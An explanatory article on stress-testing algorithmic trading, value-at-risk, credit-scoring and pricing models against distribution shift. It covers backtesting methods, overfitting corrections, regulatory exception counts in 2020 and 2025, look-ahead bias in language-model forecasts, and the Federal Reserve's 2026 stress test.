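# Stress-testing algorithmic trading and risk models against distribution shift

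## Which models are tested, and how their data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model's developers fitted it to and the data it receives in use. Stress-testing a trading algorithm or risk model against distribution shift means checking how the model behaves when those data differ. Developers can fit a model only to past data, such as share prices from earlier years or earlier borrowers' repayment records, but the firm then runs it on new prices or new loan applicants. Some difference always exists, so a tester wants to know which differences would make this particular model lose money or misjudge risk, and how likely those differences are.

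### What the models decide

Trading algorithms produce orders. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, trading counts as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines whether to send an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards, with little or no human involvement. Some algorithms choose what to buy and sell, while others split a human manager's large order into small pieces over the day. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, pointed to the extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading when it issued a briefing for national supervisors in February.

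A market-risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose. The estimate is usually value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Risk managers use VaR to cap traders' positions and to work out how much capital the bank needs, so if the estimate is too low, traders can take larger positions than the bank intended.

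Credit-scoring models estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Lenders use this estimate to decide whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge. Pricing models estimate the value of things that have no ready market price, such as a house or an option with unusual terms.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms that answered were piloting or already using AI for credit risk and underwriting. For trading and portfolio work, the share was 40% among fintechs and 42% among traditional institutions. These figures include pilots, so they show where firms are trying AI but give little indication of how many loans or trades depend on it.

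Definitions of "model" vary. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A program that sells whenever a price drops 3% in an hour counts as algorithmic trading in Paris but might not be a model under the American guidance. Testers have the same reasons to examine it, because someone picked the 3% by looking at past prices, and a changed market can make it a bad choice.

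### Two hypothetical models

Two invented models, A and B, make the rest easier to follow.

Model A trades shares once a day. Its inputs are the recent prices and trading volumes of several hundred companies, and its output is a list of shares to buy and sell. Write $V_0$ for its capital at the start and $V_t$ for its capital at the close of day $t$. Model A fails if it loses over 10% of its capital within 20 trading days:

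$$\min_{1\le t\le 20} V_t < 0.9\,V_0$$

With $50 million at the start, any close below $45 million counts, even if the model has won the money back by day 20.

Model B uses a loan applicant's income, existing debts, payment history and type of employment to predict the probability that they will default within twelve months. The model fails if the loans the lender grants in one quarter default at more than 1.5 times the predicted rate. For 5,000 loans with a predicted rate of 4%, that means more than 300 defaults when the lender expected 200.

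Each of these rules is a failure criterion, a result chosen before the test that counts as the model failing. Model A can fail through bad luck alone, even in a market exactly like the one its developers studied. Model B fails only if it is wrong about the default rate, so a quarter with many defaults doesn't count as a failure if the model predicted them and the lender charged for them.

### Covariate shift, concept drift and manipulation

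Write $x$ for a model's inputs and $y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two, splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each outcome is for a given kind of input. For Model B, $P(x)$ is the mix of applicants and $P(y\mid x)$ is how often applicants of a given kind default.

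In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a lender starts advertising on a new app and gets many more applicants with irregular earnings, but they repay at the same rate as similar applicants did before. In concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, after house prices fall, borrowers with the same incomes and credit records as before default more often because they can no longer refinance.

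These two affect a model differently. Suppose salaried applicants default at 2% and irregular earners at 10%. Model B estimates the salaried rate correctly, but its developers had few records of irregular earners, and it estimates their default rate at 5%.

| Case | Irregular earners | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Actual ÷ predicted | Same ratio if B had both rates right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
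| Original mix | 10% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 1.7 (fails) | 1.0 |
| Concept drift: both true rates double | 10% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 2.4 (fails) | 2.0 (fails) |

The model was already wrong about irregular earners, and covariate shift made that error matter by bringing in more of these applicants. Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, notes that performance typically deteriorates when inputs move to regions where the training data were scarce. Covariate shift would not harm a model with the correct $P(y\mid x)$ everywhere. Concept drift would, because it changes the relation the model learned.

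The difference also decides how much a tester can learn from old records. Under covariate shift, the expected loss on new data equals a reweighted average over the old data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\text{loss}\right]$$

In the table, weighting each old record of an irregular earner by five and each salaried one by about 0.56 would give the 6.0% without any new defaults. This works only if the old records contain enough irregular earners to reweight. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses the same separation in a validation procedure for credit models. When a score gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad, the validator first checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers can explain the drop, then whether covariate shift can, and attributes only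 the unexplained remainder to degradation of the model itself.

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) complained in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that the terminology was "non-uniform and inconsistently applied", then called any change in $P(x,y)$ concept drift and a change in $P(y\mid x)$ "class drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. The narrower usage, in which concept drift means only a change in $P(y\mid x)$, suits a tester better because of the asymmetry in the table.

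Prior-probability shift is often listed as a third category. In this kind of shift, the share of borrowers who default changes, but the characteristics of defaulters and of repayers stay the same. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with a taxonomy that includes it. Webb and colleagues point out, however, that $P(y)$ cannot change unless $P(x)$ or $P(y\mid x)$ does. If prior-probability shift raises the default rate from 4% to 8%, Bayes' rule multiplies every applicant's odds of default by about 2.1, so the shift is also concept drift.

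Real cases tend to mix the factors. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a growing economy, where wages rise and a score based on income slowly stops working. Rising wages change $P(x)$. But if people earning $40,000 are now poorer than people with that income used to be, they will also repay less reliably, which is concept drift.

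Adversarial covariate shift is a change in the inputs made by someone who gains from the model's error. Suppose a loan broker notices that Model B underrates the risk of irregular earners and steers all of them to this lender. Liang gives the worst case a precise form. Hold the model $f$ and the relation $P(y\mid x)$ fixed, and let the adversary pick any input distribution $Q$ within a set distance of the original $P$:

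$$\max_{Q:\; d^2(Q,P)\le \gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the model's error, and $\gamma$ is the adversary's budget. The distance $d$ determines what kinds of changes the adversary can make. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the adversary can only make existing kinds of input more or less frequent, as the broker does. Liang uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Under this distance, the adversary can also change inputs to values not seen in any earlier case.

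Much real manipulation does not fit this formula. An applicant who forges a payslip changes their recorded income but not their ability to repay. Once enough people do this, a recorded income of $80,000 no longer predicts the same chance of repayment, so $P(y\mid x)$ has changed as well. Unlike a recession, manipulation involves people who react when the lender changes its model. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how a defender can retrain the model on the manipulated inputs, but the adversary then changes the inputs again, so the defender stays one step behind.

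### Shifts that the models cause themselves

A model's predictions can shift the data it meets, even without an adversary or a recession. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they change the outcome they are about. Its examples include a bank's forecasts of default and forecasts of share prices, which lead people to trade and so move the prices. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that a firm meets after it deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. This distribution depends on $\theta$, but the developers fitted $\theta$ to data from before the model existed.

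The simplest example is a lending case from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A lender charges more to applicants whom its model marks as likely to default. The higher price makes the loans harder to repay, so more of these applicants default. Their features stay the same and only their outcomes change, a pattern that *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) discusses as outcome performativity. In the terms defined above, this is concept drift caused by the lender. Frequent retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can hide the problem. If the lender refits Model B to these loans, the defaults will appear to confirm its high risk estimates, even though the higher price caused some of them.

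In trading, the combined effect of many similar models matters more than the effect of any one firm's model. Suppose Model A's orders make up 0.5% of a share's daily volume and barely move its price. If forty funds, including Model A's owner, run nearly the same model at that size, the same signal sends 20% of the volume in one direction. Data from before anyone traded on that signal don't show this effect. When one fund has to sell, the falling price becomes an input to the other thirty-nine models, and those funds may sell too. Formally, the data distribution is now $\mathcal{D}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{40})$, which depends on the parameters of all forty models, and Model A's owner knows only its own.

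The Federal Reserve touches on a related problem in its guidance when it tells banks to assess model risk in aggregate, because shared assumptions, data or methods can hurt several models at once. A bank can do this for its own models, but it has no list of its competitors' models.

### Stress tests and Monte Carlo: two meanings each

In a bank stress test, a supervisor picks a severe event, such as unemployment at 10% and house prices down by a quarter, and uses models to work out what the bank would lose and how much capital would remain. The test examines the bank's balance sheet rather than the models themselves.

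Machine-learning researchers also use "stress test" to mean a test of the model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term for probing a fitted predictor by observing its outputs on specially designed inputs. One type, the shifted performance evaluation, uses test data from a distribution $P'$ that differs in a specific way from the training distribution $P$.

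The supervisor's exercise depends on the researchers' one. Her estimate of losses at 10% unemployment comes from a loss model. If the bank fitted that model to data from years when unemployment never passed 6%, the scenario is a distribution shift for the model, and the bank can pass the test because the model underestimates its losses.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently from one another under stress tests. The large experiments covered computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, but not trading or credit. Applying the finding to finance is therefore an inference, though the argument doesn't depend on the data being images or text. If the finding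 carries over, a lender has to test the exact version of Model B that will go live, and test again after each retraining, because a good result for last year's version is weak evidence about this year's.

The term "Monte Carlo" also has two uses. The method draws random numbers many times and tallies the results. Banks have long used it inside their models. To price an option, an analyst simulates thousands of possible price paths and averages the payoffs, discounted to today. To compute VaR, she simulates thousands of possible days and finds the loss that only 1% of them exceed. In both cases she takes the model's assumptions as true.

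Suppose a VaR model assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Simulation will put the 99% VaR at about 2.33% of the portfolio's value. Simulating a million days instead of ten thousand makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the assumed standard deviation if it is wrong. If the true standard deviation rises to 2%, losses will exceed 2.33% on about 12 days in a hundred, instead of the one day the bank expects.

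In a Monte Carlo-style test, the tester holds the model fixed, runs it on many randomly generated inputs, and counts how often it meets the failure criterion. The resulting failure rate has a margin of error because the number of runs is limited. The inputs come from a generator, a statistical process or simulation that the tester builds separately from the model. For the VaR model, the generator might produce years in which volatility jumps without warning, and the tester would count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. *Tactical Investment Algorithms* (Lopez de Prado, 2019) lists Monte Carlo as one of three ways to test an investment algorithm, along with resampling past data and the walk-forward method, which steps through history once and uses only the information available at each date. Lopez de Prado describes walk-forward as by far the most common. *The Three Types of Backtests*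 (Joubert, Sestovic and colleagues, 2024) reviews the same three methods.

A bank's heavy use of Monte Carlo for prices and losses is therefore not evidence either way about whether it tests its models under changed data.

### The order of the work

The tester states the failure criterion before seeing any results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can choose one that the model happens to pass. The tester then runs the model on historical data, which are real and cheap to use but contain only one history, usually one the developers have already looked at. Next, the tester runs the model through chosen crisis scenarios that are missing from its own data. Simulation then replaces these few events with thousands of random ones, so that the tester can estimate how often the model fails as well as whether it can fail. Random draws may never hit the inputs that a hostile person would pick,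 so the tester searches for those next. The firm releases the model and monitors it only after these tests.

The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Investment Model Validation* moves roughly from backtesting (comparing a model's forecasts or trades with what happened in past data) through cross-validation to simulated alternative histories. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, moves roughly from formulating the problem to searching for failures, estimating their probability, and later monitoring the system during use. A firm with little computing time might likewise search for individual failures before estimating how common failures are.

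How soon monitoring can catch a failure depends on the model. The owner of Model A sees its capital at every close and will know within 20 trading days whether the model has failed. The lender using Model B waits up to a year to learn which of a quarter's loans default. In the meantime it keeps granting new loans, and it can only look for changes in the applicants' data.

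## Testing on past data

Many techniques for testing on past data are designed to prevent leakage, which occurs when information from the test period gets into the model before the test. A leaky model does well in the backtest because its parameters already reflect some of the outcomes it is tested on, but does worse once the firm uses it.

### Keeping the test data out of the model

Suppose the owner of Model A has share prices from 2010 to 2024. In a hold-out test, the developers fit the model to the 2010–2019 prices, and the tester runs it once on the 2020–2024 prices. This prevents the simplest kind of leak, in which a model scores well on certain days because the developers fitted it to the noise in those same days.

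The developers have to split the data by date. If they set aside a random fifth of all days instead, almost every test day would fall between training days with similar volatility and the same companies rising. For Model B, a random split of old loans would measure how well the model predicts for applicants from the same years as its training data, so it would not test the model under distribution shift.

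A hold-out set also works only once. If Model A does badly on 2020–2024 and the developers change a setting and try again, their choice of setting now depends on the held-out years.

A walk-forward test repeats the exercise over successive periods. The developers fit Model A to 2010–2014 and run it on 2015, refit it to 2011–2015 and run it on 2016, and so on, so no simulated trade depends on later data. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Robert Pardo with pioneering the method in 1992. The method tests the refitting routine along with the model, which is useful because the firm will keep refitting after release.

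Cross-validation gets more out of the same data. The tester splits the fifteen years into, say, five blocks, fits the model to four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each block has been the test set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) objects that this method assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a doubtful assumption for markets, and that correlation between the training and test sets can leak information.

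Purging and an embargo remove training records that leak information at the edges of each test block. Suppose Model A predicts returns over the next 20 days, and the test block starts on 1 January 2020. The outcome of a training record from 15 December 2019 depends partly on January prices, which belong to the test block, so purging deletes that record. Training records from just after the block may have inputs computed from test-period prices, such as average volatility over the past 60 days, so an embargo drops a stretch of records there.

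Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which Lopez de Prado introduced in 2018, uses several blocks as the test at once and goes through every combination. With $N$ blocks, $k$ of them for testing, the tester gets

$$\text{splits}=\binom{N}{k},\qquad \text{complete test histories}=\frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

*Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divided its data into ten blocks and tested on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 histories. The spread of the 36 results shows how much a good result depended on the years used for fitting. The histories are not independent, though, because they all contain the same March 2020. Many of the splits also fit the model to later years and test it on earlier ones, so the results don't show what a firm could have earned.

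None of these splits helps if the list of companies leaks information about the future. Using only companies that are still listed today introduces survivorship bias, because the ones that went bankrupt along the way are missing and Model A never loses money on them.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Developers usually try many models and keep the best, which inflates its test result even when every individual test is free of leakage.

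The usual measure of a trading strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose a firm tests 100 independent strategies on one year of data, and the true Sharpe ratio of every strategy is zero. Each estimated annual Sharpe ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 such draws averages about 2.5, so an investor who saw only the best result would think that strategy was excellent.

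More years of data shrink the effect. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022), summarising work by Bailey and colleagues, gives the expected maximum over $y$ years as the one-year figure times $y^{-1/2}$. For worthless strategies this comes to:

| Independent strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
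| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The firm needs a little over six years of data to bring the expected best result of 100 independent strategies down to 1. A hundred variants of the same idea count as fewer than 100 independent strategies because their results move together. But the count should also include trials that other people ran. If the idea came from a published paper, somebody probably discarded other ideas before publishing that one.

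David Bailey and Lopez de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio as a correction. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the one that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{\kappa-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$$SR_0=\sigma_{SR}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

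Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, $T$ is the number of days, $s$ and $\kappa$ are the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns, $\sigma_{SR}$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $c\approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant.

Suppose Model A reached an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only model the firm tried, $SR_0$ is zero and the formula gives 0.9996. If it was the best of 100 worthless-looking trials, $SR_0$ is about 1.1 in annual terms and the result drops to about 0.8, well below the usual cut-off of 0.95. The test is strict because passing it requires convincing evidence that the true ratio is above 1.1, not just above zero. The best of 100 worthless strategies would have only about a 4% chance of reaching 1.5 by luck,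 yet Model A still fails. The test's weak point in practice is $N$, because a developer who kept no log of failed attempts can't supply it, and one who wants the model approved has a reason to understate it.

The probability of backtest overfitting, also from Bailey and colleagues, measures how reliable the selection process is. The tester splits the results of all candidate strategies into an even number of blocks, uses half of the blocks to pick the best strategy, and checks where that strategy ranks in the other half. She repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks in half, which makes 12,870 divisions for 16 blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median in the other half. If none of the strategies has any skill, it will be around 50%.

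*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) lists some advantages of this procedure: the two halves are always the same size, and there is no separate hold-out set, so nobody has to trust the developers to have kept one untouched. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the same blocks recur across the divisions, which makes the thousands of results highly correlated. The procedure also uses only ranks, so if all the candidates lose money, the one that loses least can come top every time and get a very good score.

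To compare validation methods, researchers need to know which strategies have skill. They can know this in a synthetic market, because they built it, but not in a real one. Arian and colleagues compared methods in a synthetic market in 2024. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, combinatorial purged cross-validation limited overfitting best, and walk-forward testing, the method most firms rely on, did less well. The ranking could differ in markets unlike the simulated ones, and a firm that wants to know what it would have earned still needs the walk-forward test.

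### Counting exceptions to a VaR forecast

Banks' VaR models go through a much simpler test, which the regulator prescribes. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, laid it out in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank compares each day's result with the one-day 99% VaR forecast and counts the exceptions over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The bank has to hold more capital if its model is in the amber or red zone.

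If the true exception rate is $p$ and the days are independent, the chance of landing in green is

$$P(X\le 4)=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For a correct model, $p$ is 1%, and the chances of zero to four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, or 89.2% in total. For a model with twice the proper exception rate, the same five terms are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, or 43.9%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates these probabilities, from which the rest of the picture follows:

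| True exception rate | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single threshold makes both kinds of error unlikely, so it uses zones. How serious the 44% is depends on how far a model with a doubled exception rate understates VaR. If returns are normally distributed, the VaR is only about 12% too low, but the gap is larger with fatter tails.

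A longer window would make the test statistically more reliable. Over 1,000 days, the same rule would put the 2% model in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and the bank's positions and the market change over that time, so the early results are weak evidence of the model's current accuracy. The count also leaves out the size of each loss, so a loss of 101% of VaR counts the same as a much larger one. Goldman Sachs had two exceptions in the third quarter of 2024, with losses of 258% and 177% of VaR, according to *US banks’ VAR shortfalls are wrapped in a black box*, by the trade publication Risk.net.

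The assumption that days are independent is the most doubtful part. When volatility jumps, a VaR model fitted to a calm year underestimates risk every day until the new data enter the model, so exceptions cluster and their number depends on distribution shift. JPMorgan Chase acknowledges in its capital disclosures that the number of exceptions can differ from the expected number if current volatility differs materially from volatility in the 12 months of data used in the calculation.

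### March 2020 and April 2025

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of 2020. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, compared with about 0.6 per quarter for a correct model.

To test whether better models would have coped, they ran several standard VaR models on a simple portfolio of one third each in shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation, which takes VaR directly from the past year's returns, had 9 exceptions. A GARCH model, which raises its volatility forecast after large price moves, had 6 when refitted every day, 9 with its parameters frozen at their 2019 values, and 11 when the data was also a week late. Refitting helped, but even the best model had about ten times the expected number of exceptions.

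The GARCH model's estimated parameters also changed, with the weight on the latest price shock rising from 0.29 to 0.39 between 6 and 28 March. The model is designed to follow changing volatility, but here the way volatility behaves had itself changed, which is concept drift.

Abboud and colleagues conclude that unusual markets, rather than deficient models, caused the exceptions. Supervisors acted on the same view. Under the US rule, a bank multiplies its VaR by 3.00 if it has up to four exceptions, by 3.40 if it has five, rising to 4.00 for ten or more. The regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its end-2019 level, and later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. The cap reduced the banks' required capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the market-risk total. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let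 firms temporarily offset the higher multiplier. The Bank's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended this on 30 September, after which firms had to apply to exclude exceptions not caused by deficiencies in their model.

The relief made sense because higher capital requirements in the middle of a crash push banks to stop lending and trading, which makes the crash worse. The largest banks' trading was also profitable overall that month, because traders earned more on new positions during the day than they lost on positions held from the evening before. The US test covers only the positions held from the evening before, so the exceptions still counted.

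Still, the distinction between a bad model and an unusual market is of little use to someone testing for distribution shift. The OCC, a US bank regulator, says that supervisors generally consider whether a "regime shift" has occurred before they adjust a bank's capital requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) now requires the EU's banking authority to consider volatility, correlations and the speed of a regime shift when it decides whether circumstances are extraordinary. A shift can therefore excuse the exceptions when regulators set capital, but a tester wants to know how the model behaves during the shift. In March 2020, it failed about ten times as often as it should have.

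The tariff shock of April 2025 was much milder. Risk.net counted 34 exceptions at US banks that quarter in *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*, the most since the 207 of early 2020. Abboud and colleagues put the number of US banks under the rule at 32 in early 2020. If the number was similar in 2025, perfectly accurate models would have produced about 20 exceptions in a quarter. The 34 exceptions in 2025 were therefore less than twice the expected number, compared with about ten times in early 2020.

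This time the automatic penalty took effect at JPMorgan. The bank had two exceptions in the quarter, bringing its total to six in nine months, and Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that its multiplier rose above the minimum for the first time since 2022. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* describes the increase as the Federal Reserve losing patience, but also cites people familiar with the bank who say it is automatic. They seem to be right, since the new multiplier was 3.5, which the US rule prescribes for six exceptions. Global Trading also reports that JPMorgan lost $188 million over its two exception days and that Goldman Sachs lost $295 million over two days.

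In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two VAR exceptions in April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. This brought Deutsche's total to four, one short of the amber zone. In *Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks’ VAR models*, European bank sources told Risk.net that it was too early to say whether regulators needed to step in.

Walker (2026), in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*, reports that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley all had losses that exceeded their value-at-risk (VAR) forecasts in the first quarter of 2026. Buttle (2026), in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reports that such exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received higher capital multipliers.

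### Language models that have read about the test period

The developers of Model A can refit it to data up to any date, but a fund that rents a large language model can't. Suppose the model's training text runs to the end of 2024 and the fund asks it to read a March 2020 headline about a company and predict its share price. The training text very likely included later articles about what happened to that company. A hold-out or walk-forward split doesn't help, because any leak happened during training, before the fund got the model.

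Good forecasts don't settle the matter either way. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) writes the model's prediction as the sum of a genuine forecast and a contribution from memory:

$$\hat\mu=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid \text{text}\,]+\gamma L$$

$L$ measures how strongly the model remembers that company in that period, and $\gamma$ measures how much that memory affects its forecasts. Both terms move the prediction towards the actual outcome, so a regression of outcomes on predictions can't separate them. The amount of memory also depends on the task, the prompt and the model, so finding no sign of memory in one forecasting question doesn't rule it out in another.

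The most direct experiment is to train models that can't have read ahead. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this from scratch with about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) for each yearly version, and compared versions that predate the headlines with the latest version run on the same headlines. Reading ahead raised the Sharpe ratio of the resulting portfolio from 3.20 to 3.65. For two versions of another model, PIT-4B, it rose from 3.37 to 3.52 and from 0.86 to 1.46. A third family, ChronoGPT, didn't show the pattern, but it performed poorly overall. The inflation thus ranged from 4% to 70% where it appeared, so no standard discount would correct for it. (A Sharpe ratio above 3 with no look-ahead is itself remarkable, and a tester would want to see the trading costs and the number of versions tried.)

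Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memory of past outcomes from existing models. Their method finds a prompt that brings out these memories and then reduces their influence on the answer. In the most affected of five models, this cut the average backtest return by 67.1%. They tested only five very large companies, which presumably appear often in the training data, so the effect may be smaller for obscure ones. In a separate comparison of eleven models, the method raised the correlation between their rankings in the backtest and after the training cutoff from 0.78 to 0.85. The correlation was already fairly high, which suggests that memory distorts the size of the returns more than the order of the models.

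*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o could have memorized data from the months between their training cutoffs, so a performance gap that appears in that period is a warning sign of memorization. The study also builds a benchmark portfolio solely from what the model has memorized about currency returns. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that an earlier testing framework, FINSABER, found that much of language models' apparent excess return vanished after controls for look-ahead and survivorship bias.

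Only data from after the model's training cutoff is certain not to have been in its training set, and there is never much of it. With one year of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would show a loss about one year in six. If the fund switches to a model with a later cutoff, it has to start collecting this data again.

### How few crises there are

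Past data contain few crises, even when a backtest has no leakage and an accurate count of the trials run. The CFA Institute Research Foundation contrasts finance, which has one history of the S&P 500, with drug trials, where researchers have hundreds of patients, each with their own history.

Suppose Model A's data include five market crises and it survived all of them. If the crises are independent and the model fails in each with probability $p$, it would survive all five with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 45%. So surviving all five can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that the model fails in almost half of all crises. Adding more companies or switching to hourly prices gives far more records but no more crises, because most shares fall together. Resampled histories have the same problem because they only rearrange the crises already in the data.

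The next crisis can also be worse than all the earlier ones. US banks have to calculate a second VaR from the most stressful period on record, and before 2020 that almost always meant 2008. On 12 March 2020, the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, rose by 24.9 points. Abboud and colleagues compare this with 7.0 points for the 99th percentile of daily moves in 2007–2009. Comparing the worst days of both periods would show a smaller gap, but they find larger one-day moves in 2020 across most markets.

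Past data is even less useful to Model B's lender, which has no repayment records for the applicants it turned down and so can't test the model on them. If its records start in 2012, they contain only one sharp rise in unemployment, in 2020, when government payments and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting. A model fitted to those years could underestimate lenders' losses from mass unemployment, and a backtest on the same years wouldn't reveal the error.

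## Testing against chosen crisis scenarios

When past data contain too few crises, a tester can write a hypothetical one. Supervisors have done this for years to check whether banks hold enough capital, and their exercises are the easiest examples to follow because they publish the scenarios. The same scenarios can also test a model, but the tester must then hold different things fixed.

### A supervisory stress test, step by step

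The Federal Reserve tested 32 large banks in 2026, starting from their balance sheets at the end of 2025. It wrote two scenarios, a baseline close to the average economic forecast and a "severely adverse" one. According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), each gives quarterly values for 28 variables up to early 2029. Sixteen describe the American economy, and the other twelve are growth, inflation and exchange rates abroad. The main shocks in the severe scenario are:

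| Variable | Change from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | up from 4.5% to 10% |
| Share prices | down 58% |
| House prices | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 39% |
| Real GDP | down 4.6% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | down from 3.7% to 0.1% |
| Gap between BBB-rated corporate and Treasury yields | up from 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points |

The Fed follows guides for most of these numbers. For example, the guide for share prices calls for a bigger fall after a bigger rise, and prices had risen 16% in 2025. Where a guide leaves a range, the Fed generally chose a value in or near the most severe third. The Fed then uses a small economic model to derive GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates from the path of unemployment. For foreign economies, it copied how far growth and inflation departed from forecasts in the 2007–2009 crisis.

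Next, the Federal Reserve (2026) feeds the scenario and each bank's own data into models that project the bank's losses, revenues and expenses. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts total losses at $708 billion over nine quarters, including $625 billion on loans. The models project that banks would lose 17.1% of their credit-card balances but only 1.5% of their first mortgages.

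Eight banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in many prices and interest rates. The Fed applies it to the positions they held on 17 October 2025. These eight and two custody banks must also absorb the default of their largest trading counterparty. Trading and counterparty losses at the ten banks come to $37 billion.

Finally, the Fed compares each bank's capital with a required minimum. The usual measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, by its risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the combined ratio of the 32 banks falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a minimum of 4.5%. First Citizens has the lowest ratio, at 6.7%. American Banker calls the combined fall the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

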